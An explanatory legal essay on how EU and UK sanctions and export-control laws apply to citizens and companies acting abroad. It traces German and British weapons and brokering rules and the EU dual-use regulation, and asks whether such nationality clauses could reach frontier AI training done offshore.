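# Nationality clauses in EU and UK sanctions and export-control law, and whether they could reach AI training abroad

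## How a state can bind its citizens and companies abroad

A nationality clause applies a law to a state's citizens, and to companies incorporated in that state, wherever they act. Most laws have no such clause. They govern conduct on the state's own territory and stop applying to a citizen who moves abroad. Sanctions are a prominent exception in Europe. The EU and the UK both apply sanctions to their own citizens and companies abroad, but their export controls do this only in part. Some of the largest AI models may in future be trained outside the territory of the governments that want to regulate them, so it matters whether an AI law could include a nationality clause.

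British sanctions apply to UK nationals anywhere in the world, according to the government's *Starter guide to UK sanctions*. They therefore bind a British engineer who lives in Dubai and works for a Dubai company with no tie to the UK, even if the equipment she services never passes through the UK. Without a licence, she may not supply anything of value to a designated person, meaning a person or body that the government has named on its sanctions list. She also may not repair or test equipment where a sanctions regime forbids technical assistance with it. British law does not stop her employer or an Indian colleague from serving the same customer.

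British arms-trade rules apply to only some of the deals she might arrange abroad. The UK's trade controls are licensing rules on arranging or assisting movements of military goods between foreign countries, and they sort those goods into three categories. The government's guide *Export controls* explains that the rules for category A (cluster munitions and torture equipment, for instance) and category B (small arms, missiles, drones, combat aircraft, tanks) apply to British people overseas. The rules for category C, which covers the rest of the military list, do not apply to what a British person does wholly overseas. The trade controls do not cover military software or technology. The engineer would therefore need a British licence to negotiate the Dubai company's sale of rifles to a buyer in a third country, but not its sale of military radios, unless the buyer's country is under an arms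 embargo.

The Export Control Organisation, the UK's licensing body at the time, considered nearly the same case in its *Guidance for the transport sector* (2010). A Briton working for a foreign transport company needed a licence to take any part in moving category A goods. For category B goods, the employee needed one only if their own tasks would or might result in delivery. Loading a truck, refuelling it or doing the paperwork did not meet that condition. The government offered open licences to salaried staff where it thought the risk was low enough. The rules also applied to Britons who had a second passport or had moved away from the UK.

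Ordinary criminal law mostly applies within a state's own territory. *Jurisdiction*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, starts from the rule that courts try an offence where it took place. Parliament has made exceptions for bribery, terrorism, murder and some other violent and sexual offences. The CPS says that only "a few offences" let courts in England and Wales try UK nationals for acts committed wholly abroad.

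### The grounds for making rules about conduct abroad

No general treaty settles when a state may legislate for people outside its borders, so the rules come from custom. Lawyers still start from the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice allowed Turkey to try a French ship's officer after a collision on the high seas. The court remarked that international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws abroad, but states have been more restrained in practice. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, finds that practice requires a sufficient connection between the state and the conduct. The legal scholar Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, likewise finds that states look for a recognised ground before they act.

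Nobody disputes in principle that a state has jurisdiction over acts on its territory. This includes an act that someone begins in the state and finishes elsewhere, or the reverse. Jurisdiction becomes contentious when the link to the territory is slight, as when American courts claimed jurisdiction over foreigners because a payment had cleared through a bank in New York.

The effects principle goes further and covers conduct that takes place wholly abroad but does substantial harm at home. American courts developed it against foreign cartels in the 1940s, and the EU has since used it in competition cases against American technology companies. Its limits remain unsettled. Nagel (2023) holds in *Unilateral Extraterritorial Sanctions* that the effects must be direct, foreseeable and substantial, and notes that the principle is most controversial when the conduct is lawful where it happens.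 Governments broadly agree that cartels are harmful, but they agree much less about whom to sanction.

A state may also protect itself against foreign acts that threaten its security or basic functions, such as espionage or the counterfeiting of its currency. Kamminga describes this protective principle as uncontested in itself but ill-defined in its conditions. Nagel would confine it to threats to the state's own security and government functions, which leaves out most foreign policy. Ryngaert reads the law more loosely and finds no fixed limit on the kinds of threat that qualify. On either reading, a government that relies on this ground must expect an argument about what counts as a threat. (Two other grounds, the nationality of the victim and the gravity of crimes such as genocide and torture, have little to do with the regulation of trade.)

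Relying on nationality avoids much of this. The active personality principle allows a state to regulate its nationals' conduct abroad, and the state needs to show only that the person is its citizen or that the company is one of its own. Kamminga traces the principle to before the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and Ryngaert calls it "largely uncontested".

The nationality principle is widely accepted, but the reasons scholars give for it are less solid. The traditional one is allegiance: a state protects its citizens abroad, so they owe its laws some respect in return. Critics answer that a crime in a distant country may not affect public order at home, and a few reject the principle for that reason. Ryngaert thinks allegiance alone cannot justify the principle, but adds that people who offend abroad may offend again at home, and that the host country may expect the home country to take some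 responsibility for its citizens. A more practical reason is that many states refuse to extradite their own citizens, who could otherwise escape trial by going home. The UK does extradite its nationals, according to the government's *Note on the investigation and prosecution of crimes of universal jurisdiction*, and this may help explain why British criminal law has used the principle sparingly.

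Many states limit their own use of nationality-based jurisdiction. Common-law countries tend to reserve it for serious offences. Other states require double criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime at home and in the country where it took place. Ryngaert sees no sign that international law demands either limit. If double criminality were required, a sanctions ban on dealing with a designated person would achieve little abroad, because it would apply only in countries with the same ban.

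States do not accept every law based on nationality. Most governments tax only people who live or earn income on their territory. The United States also taxes its citizens who live abroad, which other countries widely regard as unjustified, though it may well be lawful. Kamminga warns more generally that a law is not automatically lawful because it fits one of the recognised grounds for jurisdiction. A nationality rule has a strong legal basis, but it can still cause friction when it conflicts with what the host state permits.

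European governments have had particular reason to prefer nationality to the broader grounds. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying American-origin equipment and technology to a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Communities objected that a state cannot keep control of goods based on their origin after they leave its territory. *Territorial Extension in EU Sanctions Law* (Manfredi, 2026) traces that objection through to the EU's current guidelines, which commit the EU to avoiding extraterritorial legislation that breaches international law. EU sanctions therefore rest on territory, the nationality of a member state and incorporation under a member state's law. Pressure to reach further has grown nonetheless. *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (United Nations International Law Commission, 2014) attributes the spread of extraterritorial laws partly to the movement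 of people across borders and the growing number of multinational corporations.

### What enforcement needs

Even when a state may make rules for conduct abroad, it cannot lawfully enforce them there without the host state's consent. The *Lotus* judgment was much stricter about enforcing rules abroad than about making them, and states have followed it on enforcement. British officers would therefore need the UAE's consent to arrest the engineer in Dubai, search her employer's office or inspect its machines. Kamminga calls enforcement without consent "absolutely unlawful".

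Enforcement therefore depends on what the home state can reach from its own territory. The engineer may fly back to Britain, or keep a house and a bank account there. A company may have its headquarters, customers and cash there. *Notice to exporters 2019/06* (2019) gives a small example from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which enforces the trade controls. HMRC took £10,234.26 from a British trader who had dealt in body armour without a licence, although the goods were never exported from the UK. Wherever the trading took place, HMRC had a British business to collect from. Some of the trading probably took place in Britain, because the notice directs other traders to the general licence for category C goods.

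If the person and the money stay abroad, the home state depends on the host state's cooperation. It can request extradition or help with gathering evidence and serving papers, usually under a treaty and sometimes through informal contact between police forces. The host state can refuse. It may decline to extradite someone for conduct that its own law allows, so double criminality can still prevent extradition even if the home state did not make it a condition of the offence.

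Documents and data are a partial exception. Courts and regulators sometimes order a company within their reach to hand over records it keeps abroad, and banking supervisors have done this for years. Such an order has effects abroad even though no official crosses a border. Western states increasingly issue these orders for data on foreign servers, and Ryngaert considers their legality unresolved.

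A host state that strongly objects can also pass a blocking statute, a law that forbids people to comply with another country's rules. The UK passed one in 1980 and the EU in 1996, both against American measures. An employee or company subject to both the foreign rules and the blocking statute then has to break one of them.

### Which companies count as nationals

Companies also have a nationality, normally that of the country where they are incorporated. The International Court of Justice took this approach in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), where it looked to the country under whose law the company existed rather than the nationality of its shareholders, and again in *Diallo* (2007).

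A branch abroad is part of the company that opened it, so the home state's nationality rules cover it, but a subsidiary is a separate legal person. If the engineer worked for the Dubai branch of a British company, British sanctions would bind both her and her employer. If she worked for the company's Dubai-incorporated subsidiary instead, the sanctions would still bind her but normally not the subsidiary, even if the British parent owned every share.

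The Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) needs a link to the UK before it enforces sanctions. According to its *UK Financial Sanctions FAQs*, that link may arise where a British company directs what its foreign subsidiary does. Such a case rests on the British company's own conduct and does not treat the subsidiary as British. The subsidiary's British directors and staff are also bound as individuals.

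The United States has at times gone further and applied sanctions to foreign companies because Americans own or control them, notably over Cuba and Iran. The European Communities protested against this basis for jurisdiction in 1982. Nagel argues that it is not generally accepted, since only the United States uses it, and that it contradicts the court's test of incorporation. She attributes the decline in protests in recent years to the overlap between American sanctions and those of other countries, which leaves subsidiaries in much the same position under either.

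Incorporation is an easy test to apply, but a company can avoid it by creating a foreign subsidiary. Ryngaert lists anti-evasion among the rarer grounds for jurisdiction that international law appears to permit. It lets a state apply its law to an artificial arrangement that has no commercial substance and was set up to avoid that law. Nagel treats anti-evasion as a new ground that states ought to recognise, so it is less secure than nationality. In any case, it would not cover a foreign subsidiary with its own staff, premises and customers merely because the parent found the local law convenient.

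### Sanctions, export controls and offshore training

Sanctions and export controls often apply to the same shipment, but they work differently. Sanctions target a named person, a ship, an industry or a whole country. To comply, a company first finds out whom it is dealing with and who owns them. Export controls apply to an item or its use. According to the government's guide *UK strategic export controls*, the exporter checks whether the goods, software or technology appear on a control list. Some listed items are purely military, while others, such as certain valves, chemicals and machine tools, are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. An unlisted item may still need a licence if the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that someone intends it for a weapons programme.

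A nationality clause fits sanctions better than export controls. A ban on dealing with a target makes sense wherever the citizen is, since money paid from Dubai helps the target as much as money paid from London. An export control applies when something leaves the territory, and goods have no nationality that would keep them under the home state's law abroad. To control what citizens do with items that were never in the country, a government has to add separate rules on brokering (arranging a deal in goods located abroad) or on technical assistance.

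Like an export control, a rule on AI training would single out an activity by its nature and scale. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable AI models of its day. The developer passes huge amounts of data through many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The run is offshore if the data centre is outside the state that wants to regulate it. A developer might choose such a site for cheap and plentiful electricity, quick building permits or a host government's money, or to avoid regulation at home. The people who design, start and supervise the run can work from another country and copy the finished model back within hours. If they work from London, the UK may be able to regulate their part in the run on the basis of territory, but nationality becomes important once they have moved abroad too.

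## Weapons engineers and arms brokers: the first controls on nationals abroad, 1990 to 2012

Until about 1990, European governments tried to stop the spread of weapons mainly by licensing what left their territory. Customs officers could inspect a shipment of machine parts or chemicals, but they had little to inspect when an engineer flew to Baghdad with a design in his head, or when a dealer in England sold an African buyer Chinese rifles that never passed through Britain. After scandals exposed this gap, Germany and Britain introduced rules for their citizens abroad.

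### German engineers in Libya and Iraq

In January 1989 *The New York Times* reported that Imhausen-Chemie, a chemical company in south-west Germany, had helped Libya build a poison-gas plant at Rabta. The company had disguised the project as a pharmaceutical plant in Hong Kong. The German government first played down the reports, then had to concede they were right. In 1990 a court in Mannheim sentenced the company's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, to five years in prison.

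Iraq was a larger embarrassment. German companies had supplied much of the equipment for its chemical weapons plants in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors also learned how much German engineers had contributed to Iraq's gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. Karl-Heinz Schaab, who had worked on centrifuges for the German company MAN, sold the Iraqis secret designs and went to Baghdad to help them. German prosecutors wanted him for treason, but he had gone to Brazil, which refused to extradite him. He eventually returned to Germany, and in 1999 a Munich court gave him a suspended sentence. The treason charge applied because he had handed over state secrets, so it would not have covered an engineer who brought the Iraqis only his training and experience.

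German weapons law at the time mostly covered the movement of goods. In one case, exporters shipped a gas they believed was high-purity tritium, which boosts the yield of nuclear warheads. The courts convicted them of an attempted offence for transporting and exporting the gas without a permit. If the same people had gone abroad to help someone produce tritium, no export would have taken place.

The general criminal code did not fill the gap. It covered many crimes that Germans committed abroad, but normally only if the host country punished the same conduct, and Libya was unlikely to prosecute someone for building a weapons plant that its own government had ordered.

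### Germany's rules for its citizens

The German parliament rewrote the War Weapons Control Act (*Kriegswaffenkontrollgesetz*, 1961) in 1990, and a new full version appeared that November. Section 21 is the nationality clause. Its current wording, reproduced in lexmea's *§ 21 KrWaffKontrG*, applies a list of weapons offences to acts outside Germany if the offender is German, regardless of the law where the act takes place. This removes the requirement of double criminality, under which the act must also be a crime in that country. A German chemist who makes nerve agent for a foreign government therefore commits a German crime even if that government employs her to do it.

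The list covers weapons that Germany has renounced or banned outright, and leaves out ordinary war weapons such as rifles and tanks. The copy of the Act on the website of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2018) has separate penal sections for nuclear weapons, for biological and chemical weapons, and for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Section 21 applies the last two sections in full to acts committed abroad. It applies only some paragraphs of the nuclear section, chiefly those on serious cases in which the offender endangers Germany's security, its foreign relations or peace between nations.

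Section 21 applies abroad only to German citizens, so it does not cover a foreign engineer who lives in Germany and does the work elsewhere. Courts cannot convict a company under it, because German criminal law punishes only people, but the authorities can fine a company for what its managers do.

A criminal offence is poorly suited to unclear cases, such as an engineer who services pumps at a plant that might have a military purpose. Germany therefore added licensing rules, now in sections 49 onwards of the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance. They can require a German to get a licence before giving technical assistance in a country outside the EU. The requirement usually applies once BAFA, the federal export licensing office, notifies them that the assistance would serve a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon or a missile that could carry one. Someone who already knows this has to tell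 BAFA and wait for its decision. The ordinance has a similar rule for assistance with military uses in countries under an arms embargo.

These rules have to mention Germans because German trade law otherwise classifies people by where they live. The Foreign Trade and Payments Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz (the justice ministry), defines a foreigner as anyone who is not a resident. A German living in Dubai is therefore a foreigner, while a Turkish citizen living in Cologne is not. If the rules had not named Germans, a German engineer could have escaped them by moving abroad. In September 2021 the government adapted the Act and the ordinance to a new EU dual-use regulation through the Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Verordnung zur Änderung des Außenwirtschaftsgesetzes und der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (2021). The EU regulation has its own technical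 assistance rules, which rely mainly on residence and establishment.

### British weapons offences committed abroad

The Chemical Weapons Act 1996, Britain's first control of this kind, makes it a crime to use, develop, produce, possess or transfer a chemical weapon. Section 3 applies the ban to acts done anywhere, but outside the UK it binds only UK nationals, Scottish partnerships and bodies incorporated under the law of any part of the UK. Parliament had little choice about covering individuals, because the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to extend its criminal law to prohibited acts by its nationals anywhere in the world. The convention also removes most of the diplomatic risk of applying the ban abroad, since nearly every other state has accepted the same ban.

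The older ban on biological weapons, in the Biological Weapons Act 1974, did not at first cover UK persons abroad. Parliament extended it to them in section 44 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, which became law three months after the attacks of 11 September. Section 47 created matching nuclear offences. A UK person anywhere in the world commits a crime by developing, producing, possessing or transferring a nuclear weapon, or by making military preparations to use one. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

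All these laws use nearly the same definition of a UK person, which is wider than "British citizen". It includes people from the overseas territories, British Overseas citizens, the few remaining British subjects, British protected persons, and British Nationals (Overseas), a status that many Hong Kong residents hold. Some of these people have never lived in Britain and have no automatic right to do so. The Act also allows the government to extend the nuclear offences to companies incorporated in the Channel Islands, the Isle of Man or a colony, which the term "UK company" would not ordinarily cover.

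### Help to foreigners: section 50

A ban on making weapons may not cover a citizen who helps someone else make them. In ordinary criminal law, an accomplice's guilt depends on the main offender having committed a crime. Suppose a British chemist living abroad teaches a local colleague to make nerve agent for the country's army. The colleague commits no British crime, because he is a foreigner acting outside the UK. On the usual principles, the chemist would therefore not be guilty as an accomplice.

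Section 50 of the 2001 Act solves this with a hypothetical. The prosecution has to establish four things:

1. The person who does the main act, here the colleague, is not a UK person and acts outside the UK.
2. The same act would breach the British ban on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons if a UK person did it. The court in effect imagines that the colleague is British and asks whether he would then be guilty.
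3. The accused aided, abetted, counselled, procured or incited that act. These are the traditional English terms for helping or encouraging a crime, and they cover advice and persuasion as well as supplies.
4. The accused either did this in the UK or is a UK person.

The fourth point applies differently inside and outside the UK. A French chemist who gives the same lesson by video from London commits the offence, because section 50 covers anyone in the UK. If she moves to Paris and carries on, the section no longer applies to her, though it would still apply to a British chemist who did the same. The official *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 Explanatory Notes* (2001) describe only the UK person who helps from abroad, but the section also covers anyone who helps from within the UK.

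Britain judges only what its own citizen did. It claims no authority over the foreign colleague in his own country, and it does not have to show that he broke any law there. Section 50 therefore stays within the active personality principle, even if the weapon, the factory and everyone else involved are foreign.

For nuclear weapons, section 47 already covers some of this conduct. Its definition of taking part in development or production includes any act that helps another person gain the capability to make or use a nuclear weapon, if the helper knows or has reason to believe that it does. A British engineer who improves a foreign state's bomb design could therefore commit the main offence. Section 50 is more useful against someone who incites or advises the act from a distance.

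Someone accused of helping with a nuclear weapon may also raise any defence open to a person accused of being an accomplice to the main offence. If the charge concerns possession or transfer, the accused may argue that they did not know, and had no reason to think, that the object was a nuclear weapon. Once they produce enough evidence to raise this defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Secretary of State may also authorise nuclear work in advance.

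Section 50 carries the same maximum sentence as section 47, life imprisonment. A director or manager can also be guilty if the company commits either offence with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. Neglect can cover an executive who didn't know what the company was doing but should have been paying attention.

Section 51 allows courts in any part of the UK to try an offence committed abroad as if it had been committed in that part. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a prosecution also needs the consent of a senior law officer, which is a useful check on cases that could upset another government.

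The Act's investigative powers remain domestic, so officers cannot use them to search a laboratory overseas. Under section 52 a magistrate can issue a warrant to search premises, and officers have a month to use it. They may demand electronic information that is "accessible from the premises", so they could use a computer in Manchester to obtain files stored on a server overseas.

### The Scott inquiry and the gap in export law

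The scandal that changed British export law involved goods exported from Britain. In the late 1980s Matrix Churchill, a Coventry company, sold Iraq machine tools that could make shells and other munitions. Customs prosecuted three of its executives for deceiving the licensing authorities. The trial collapsed in November 1992 after a former minister, Alan Clark, admitted in court that the government had known the tools might have a military use. The prime minister, John Major, asked a judge, Sir Richard Scott, to investigate.

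Much of Scott's report, published in February 1996, dealt with what ministers had told Parliament and what they had withheld from the defence. He also criticised the legal basis for export controls, an emergency law passed in 1939 that no government had replaced. It gave ministers sweeping powers over goods entering or leaving the country, with little supervision by Parliament. But they had no general power over brokers whose goods travelled between two foreign countries, or over technical knowledge sent abroad by email.

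Later that year another case drew attention to the brokering gap. Documents found in Zaire showed that Mil-Tec, a company registered in the Isle of Man, had arranged arms deliveries to the Rwandan government's forces during the 1994 genocide. The arms came from countries such as Albania and Israel and did not pass through Britain. The British order that gave legal force to the UN arms embargo on Rwanda did not extend to the Isle of Man.

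The Export Control Act 2002 replaced the 1939 law. It let ministers control technology transfers, technical assistance and trade between foreign countries as well as exports, and apply some of those controls to UK persons abroad. The first orders under it, including the *Export of Goods, Transfer of Technology and Provision of Technical Assistance (Control) Order* (2003), took effect in 2004. The Export Control Organisation later wrote that the trade controls "broke new ground", because Britain had never had a general framework for regulating such trade.

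Article 19 of *The Export Control Order 2008*, which succeeded those orders, is Britain's nearest equivalent to the German rules on technical assistance. It forbids anyone to give assistance from the UK to a person or place abroad if they know that it relates to something intended for weapons of mass destruction, or if the government has told them that it may be. A second paragraph applies the same ban to a UK person who gives the help from one foreign country to another, or within a single foreign country. The ban covers the supply, manufacture, maintenance and use of "anything" with such a purpose, so it includes a cooling pump as well as a warhead. Recruiting another engineer to do the work counts as indirect assistance.

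Article 11 deals in the same way with software and technology that a UK person sends from one foreign country to another, but exempts material already in the public domain. Article 19 has no such exemption, so an engineer who explains a design to a weapons team is not exempt just because the design has been published. The government can license the activity under either article. The order therefore suits uncertain cases, where an official may want to stop the work before anyone has committed a crime as serious as those in the 2001 Act.

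The British order is narrower than the German ordinance in one respect, because its general rule on technical assistance abroad covers only weapons of mass destruction. The order also controls exports and electronic transfers from the UK for military end use, but this control does not apply to a British engineer's work on conventional weapons overseas. For embargoed countries, Britain restricts that kind of help through sanctions regulations.

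### Which trade controls follow a British broker

The first trade controls, which began in 2004, mostly covered brokering done in Britain. They applied to UK persons abroad only when the trade involved torture equipment, long-range missiles or deliveries to embargoed destinations. After a review in 2007, the government sorted the goods into the present three categories, and by April 2009 the 2008 order had put the new rules in a single text.

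The difference in reach comes from the articles' opening words. Articles 20, 21 and 22, on embargoed destinations, category A and category B, each start by saying that they apply to persons acting in the UK and to "United Kingdom persons". Article 23, on category C, has no such opening and refers only to any person. British courts presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Parliament has provided otherwise, so the government reads article 23 as not covering deals done entirely abroad. A broker who does part of a category C deal from Britain still needs a licence.

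| Goods | Examples | UK persons abroad | Finance, insurance or advertising alone | Transport alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | Cluster munitions, electric-shock batons, leg irons | Bound | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Category B | Small arms, portable anti-aircraft missiles, drones, tanks | Bound | No licence needed | Licence needed, except for a subcontractor of another carrier that the rules already cover |
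| Category C | The rest of the military list, some riot-control substances | Free to act if wholly overseas | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Any category, to an embargoed destination | As above | Bound | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The controls on categories A and B apply if the broker knows, or has reason to believe, that the deal may take the goods from one foreign country to another. A broker can commit the offence before any goods are supplied, because the order covers agreeing to supply them and any act "calculated to promote" their supply. For categories B and C, the order exempts people who promote a contract without payment, so a Briton who passes on a sales lead as a favour needs no licence for rifles but would need one for cluster bombs. The maximum sentence for unlicensed trading is ten years.

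The Export Control Organisation justified the categories by how much legitimate trade there was in each. It called category A goods "inherently undesirable" and saw little or no lawful market for them, so banning British citizens from trading in them anywhere in the world would barely affect legitimate business. Category B goods caused "heightened concern", but governments regularly bought them lawfully, so the organisation aimed the controls at the main participants in a deal and largely spared those who provided supporting services. It thought controls on Britons overseas were unnecessary for all other goods.

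The parliamentary committees that scrutinised arms exports contested that last judgment, and pressed for years to extend the controls on British brokers abroad to the whole military list. Without this change, a broker in Leeds could avoid the licence for category C goods by doing the same deal from Dubai. But a full extension would have required every Briton employed by a foreign defence company to check British law before closing an ordinary sale. Instead, in April 2014 the government added combat aircraft, battle tanks, large artillery and certain warships to category B, in line with the brokering duties in the new Arms Trade Treaty.

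The embargo rule has since become much less important. According to *Export controls*, article 20 does not apply to arms embargoes made under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018. The sanctions regulations now govern brokering for countries under those embargoes.

### Knight, Hyde and Ranger

John Knight, a British arms dealer, was the first person to go to prison under the trade controls. In November 2007 a court sentenced him to four years for arranging to move 130 machine guns from Iran to Kuwait without a licence.

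Gary Hyde, a dealer from near York, worked on a much larger scale. In 2007 he brokered a shipment from China to Nigeria of about 80,000 rifles and pistols and 32 million rounds of ammunition. He earned more than a million dollars in commission and hid it in Liechtenstein. Southwark Crown Court sentenced him to seven years in December 2012 for trading without a licence and concealing the money.

Michael Ranger had begun a three-and-a-half-year prison sentence a few months earlier, in July 2012, for trying to sell North Korean surface-to-air missiles to Azerbaijan. European states had maintained an arms embargo on Azerbaijan since its war with Armenia in the early 1990s. Ranger lived in England and did much of his negotiating with his North Korean contact by email.

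None of these convictions rested on nationality alone. Knight's and Hyde's could not have, because their deals predated the three categories and neither Kuwait nor Nigeria was under embargo. The law at the time covered small-arms deals like theirs only if the dealer did at least part of the brokering in Britain, and a foreigner running the same business from York would have committed the same offence. The embargo rule in Ranger's case did apply to UK persons abroad, but he too had worked partly in Britain, so the prosecution did not need to rely on his nationality.

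Small arms are now in category B, so prosecutors could charge a British broker who arranged the same Nigerian deal entirely from Beijing. The charge could be harder to prove, however. Investigators could search Hyde's and Ranger's premises in England for emails and contracts, but they would need China's help to search an office in Beijing. The early convictions may therefore reflect where evidence was easiest to collect as much as where British brokers were breaking the law.

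## EU dual-use controls, 2000 to 2026: residence in place of nationality

Germany and Britain both named their own citizens in their rules on weapons work abroad, but no obligation in the EU's main dual-use law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), depends on EU citizenship. The regulation applies to people who act from EU territory and, for technical assistance, also to EU residents who travel abroad. It therefore covers a Brazilian who lives in Amsterdam but not a Dutch citizen who has emigrated and works abroad. EU sanctions, by contrast, apply to EU citizens everywhere.

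### From the 2000 joint action to the 2009 regulation

On 22 June 2000 the Council of the European Union adopted two measures. Regulation 1334/2000 applied directly in every member state and controlled exports of dual-use goods, software and technology, including technology sent by fax or email. It excluded services that required a person to cross a border. The *Council Joint Action of 22 June 2000* (2000/401/CFSP) dealt with those services.

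The Council needed two measures because the EU's powers were limited. The regulation was based on the EU's power over trade, and it was unclear whether that power covered services that people travel to provide. The joint action was based on foreign policy cooperation. It required governments to change their own laws and placed no duty directly on an engineer or a company.

Governments disagreed about how strict the rules on technical assistance should be. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of Proceedings* (1999), the record of a working party meeting that November, shows Germany pressing for quick adoption of its draft. The draft required a licence for technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction, while the Netherlands had proposed a ban. France saw no urgency and thought the draft needed clarifying. The final text let each government choose between a ban and a licence.

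The joint action covered help that a person or company "established in the European Community" gave outside it. Governments had to control such help if it was for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or for missiles that could carry them. For other military uses in countries under an arms embargo, they only had to consider controls. Germany already had a nationality rule for weapons offences, but the joint action did not include it.

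The next regulation, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), added controls on brokering. It defined a broker as someone "resident or established" in a member state who provided the service from EU territory to a foreign country. The definition therefore covered neither a non-resident dealer visiting Paris nor a Parisian who arranged the whole deal from Dubai. The regulation still excluded services that involved people crossing borders, which left travelling engineers to the joint action and national law.

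### The Commission's 2016 proposal

The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, made clear that the EU's trade power includes technical assistance that involves crossing a border. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, then reviewed the whole dual-use control system. Its impact assessment, *Report on the EU Export Control Policy Review* (2016), described the existing controls as "essentially based on physical geography". Customs officers cannot stop technology sent by email at the border, and the Commission cited expert reports that such transfers, including technical assistance, were playing a growing part in the spread of weapons.

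The same document came close to recommending a nationality clause. It warned that the regulation did not address evasion by "EU persons in third countries", and suggested applying the controls to such people wherever they were, as sanctions law does. The explanatory part of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) repeated the idea.

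The draft articles did not carry it out. They defined brokers and suppliers of technical assistance by residence or establishment, then added companies "owned or controlled" by a resident, and anyone else who provided the service from the EU. None of these groups included a Dutch citizen who lived and worked in Dubai. The Commission meant to cover the Dubai subsidiary of a Dutch company, but the draft may not have done so, because the definitions ended with a condition about acting from the EU into a foreign country. If that condition applied to every group, the draft would have covered the subsidiary only when it worked from EU territory.

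The European Parliament largely supported the Commission's proposal or wanted to go further, according to SIPRI (2019), the Stockholm peace research institute. In its negotiating position of June 2019, the Council rejected many of the proposed changes and kept large parts of the old text. The 2021 regulation has no ownership test and no general ban on circumvention. An ownership test would have been awkward anyway, because Europe had protested against the American one in 1982.

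### Exporters, brokers and providers of technical assistance

The 2021 regulation has a different test for each role. The tests for an exporter all depend on something leaving EU territory. An exporter of goods is normally the person who holds the contract with the foreign buyer and has the power to decide that the goods leave the EU. For software and technology, the exporter is whoever decides to send them abroad electronically or make them available there. A traveller who carries controlled items in personal baggage can also be an exporter. If the contract gives a foreign company the right to dispose of the items, the exporter is the contracting party resident or established in the EU.

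A broker is now anyone who provides brokering services from EU territory into a foreign country. The European Union dropped the residence condition to cover foreign companies that broker from within the EU. The definition still excludes a French citizen who brokers from Dubai, because that person is not acting from EU territory.

Only the definition of a provider of technical assistance uses residence to cover conduct abroad. It includes:

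- anyone who provides the assistance from EU territory into a foreign country;
- anyone "resident or established in a Member State" who provides it within a foreign country;
- anyone "resident or established in a Member State" who provides it to a resident of a foreign country during that person's temporary stay in the EU.

The last group includes a Delft laboratory that trains a visiting engineer, who then takes the knowledge home.

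The regulation does not define "resident" or "established". Most cases are easy, but an engineer who keeps a family home in Utrecht and spends eight months of the year in Abu Dhabi would be harder to classify. A court could look to the EU's customs code, because a recital to the regulation calls for consistency with the code's terms where possible. The code treats people as established where they habitually live, and a company as established in the EU if it has its registered office, headquarters or a permanent place of business there. On that reading, an American company's Frankfurt office could bring the company within the rules, while a Dutch company's separately incorporated subsidiary in Dubai would normally stay outside them.

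### When a broker or engineer needs a licence

Exports of items on the EU's control list need a licence whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Article 6 on brokering and Article 8 on technical assistance are much narrower. They apply to items on the same list, but only if the items are or may be intended for one of these uses:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them;
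- a military use in a country under an arms embargo, such as making parts for weapons;
- parts for military goods that someone exported from a member state illegally.

The duty also depends on what the broker or engineer knows. If the national licensing authority has told them that the items are or may be intended for such a use, they need a licence. If they find out for themselves that the items are intended for it, they must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Suspicion alone creates no duty under the EU rules, although member states may impose one.

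Technical assistance includes repair, development, manufacture, assembly, testing and maintenance, as well as advice and training in person, by phone or online. But Article 8 is narrower than the joint action of 2000 in one respect, because it requires a link to a listed item, which the joint action generally did not. An engineer who helps a nuclear weapons programme repair an unlisted pump is outside Article 8, even if she knows what the pump is for. Article 8 is also limited to certain end uses, so an EU resident who flies to the Gulf to train a commercial AI model needs no licence under it, whether or not the data centre's chips are on the control list.

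Article 8 also has several exemptions. The first covers help given in a few partner countries or to their residents. These countries include the United States, Japan and the UK, but not the United Arab Emirates.

Another exemption covers the transfer of information that is in the public domain or basic scientific research. Information is in the public domain if anyone may pass it on freely, even if it is copyrighted. Basic research seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and is not mainly directed at a specific practical aim. An engineer may therefore explain a published paper to a foreign weapons laboratory without an Article 8 licence. The exemption is for transferring information, so it probably does not cover using the paper's method to adjust the laboratory's equipment.

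A company licensed to export a machine may also provide the minimum help needed to install, operate, check or repair it. The remaining exemptions cover the official work of member states' authorities, support for their armed forces, and certain missile technology purposes that the regulation lists separately.

### A Dutch engineer at home, on a trip and after emigrating

Suppose a Dutch engineer helps a factory outside the EU and the partner countries run a machine tool that is on the control list. No exemption applies, and the Dutch authorities have told him that the factory might use the tool to make parts for missiles that can carry nuclear warheads.

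If the engineer gives the help online from Amsterdam, he needs a licence because he is providing technical assistance from the EU. A Brazilian tourist who did the same from an Amsterdam hotel would need one too. If the engineer also emails the factory technology on the control list, he is an exporter and needs an export licence regardless of how the factory will use it.

If he flies out for a week and does all the work at the factory, he still needs a licence, this time because he lives in the Netherlands. His Brazilian neighbour would also need one for the same trip, but a Dutch colleague who already lived near the factory would not.

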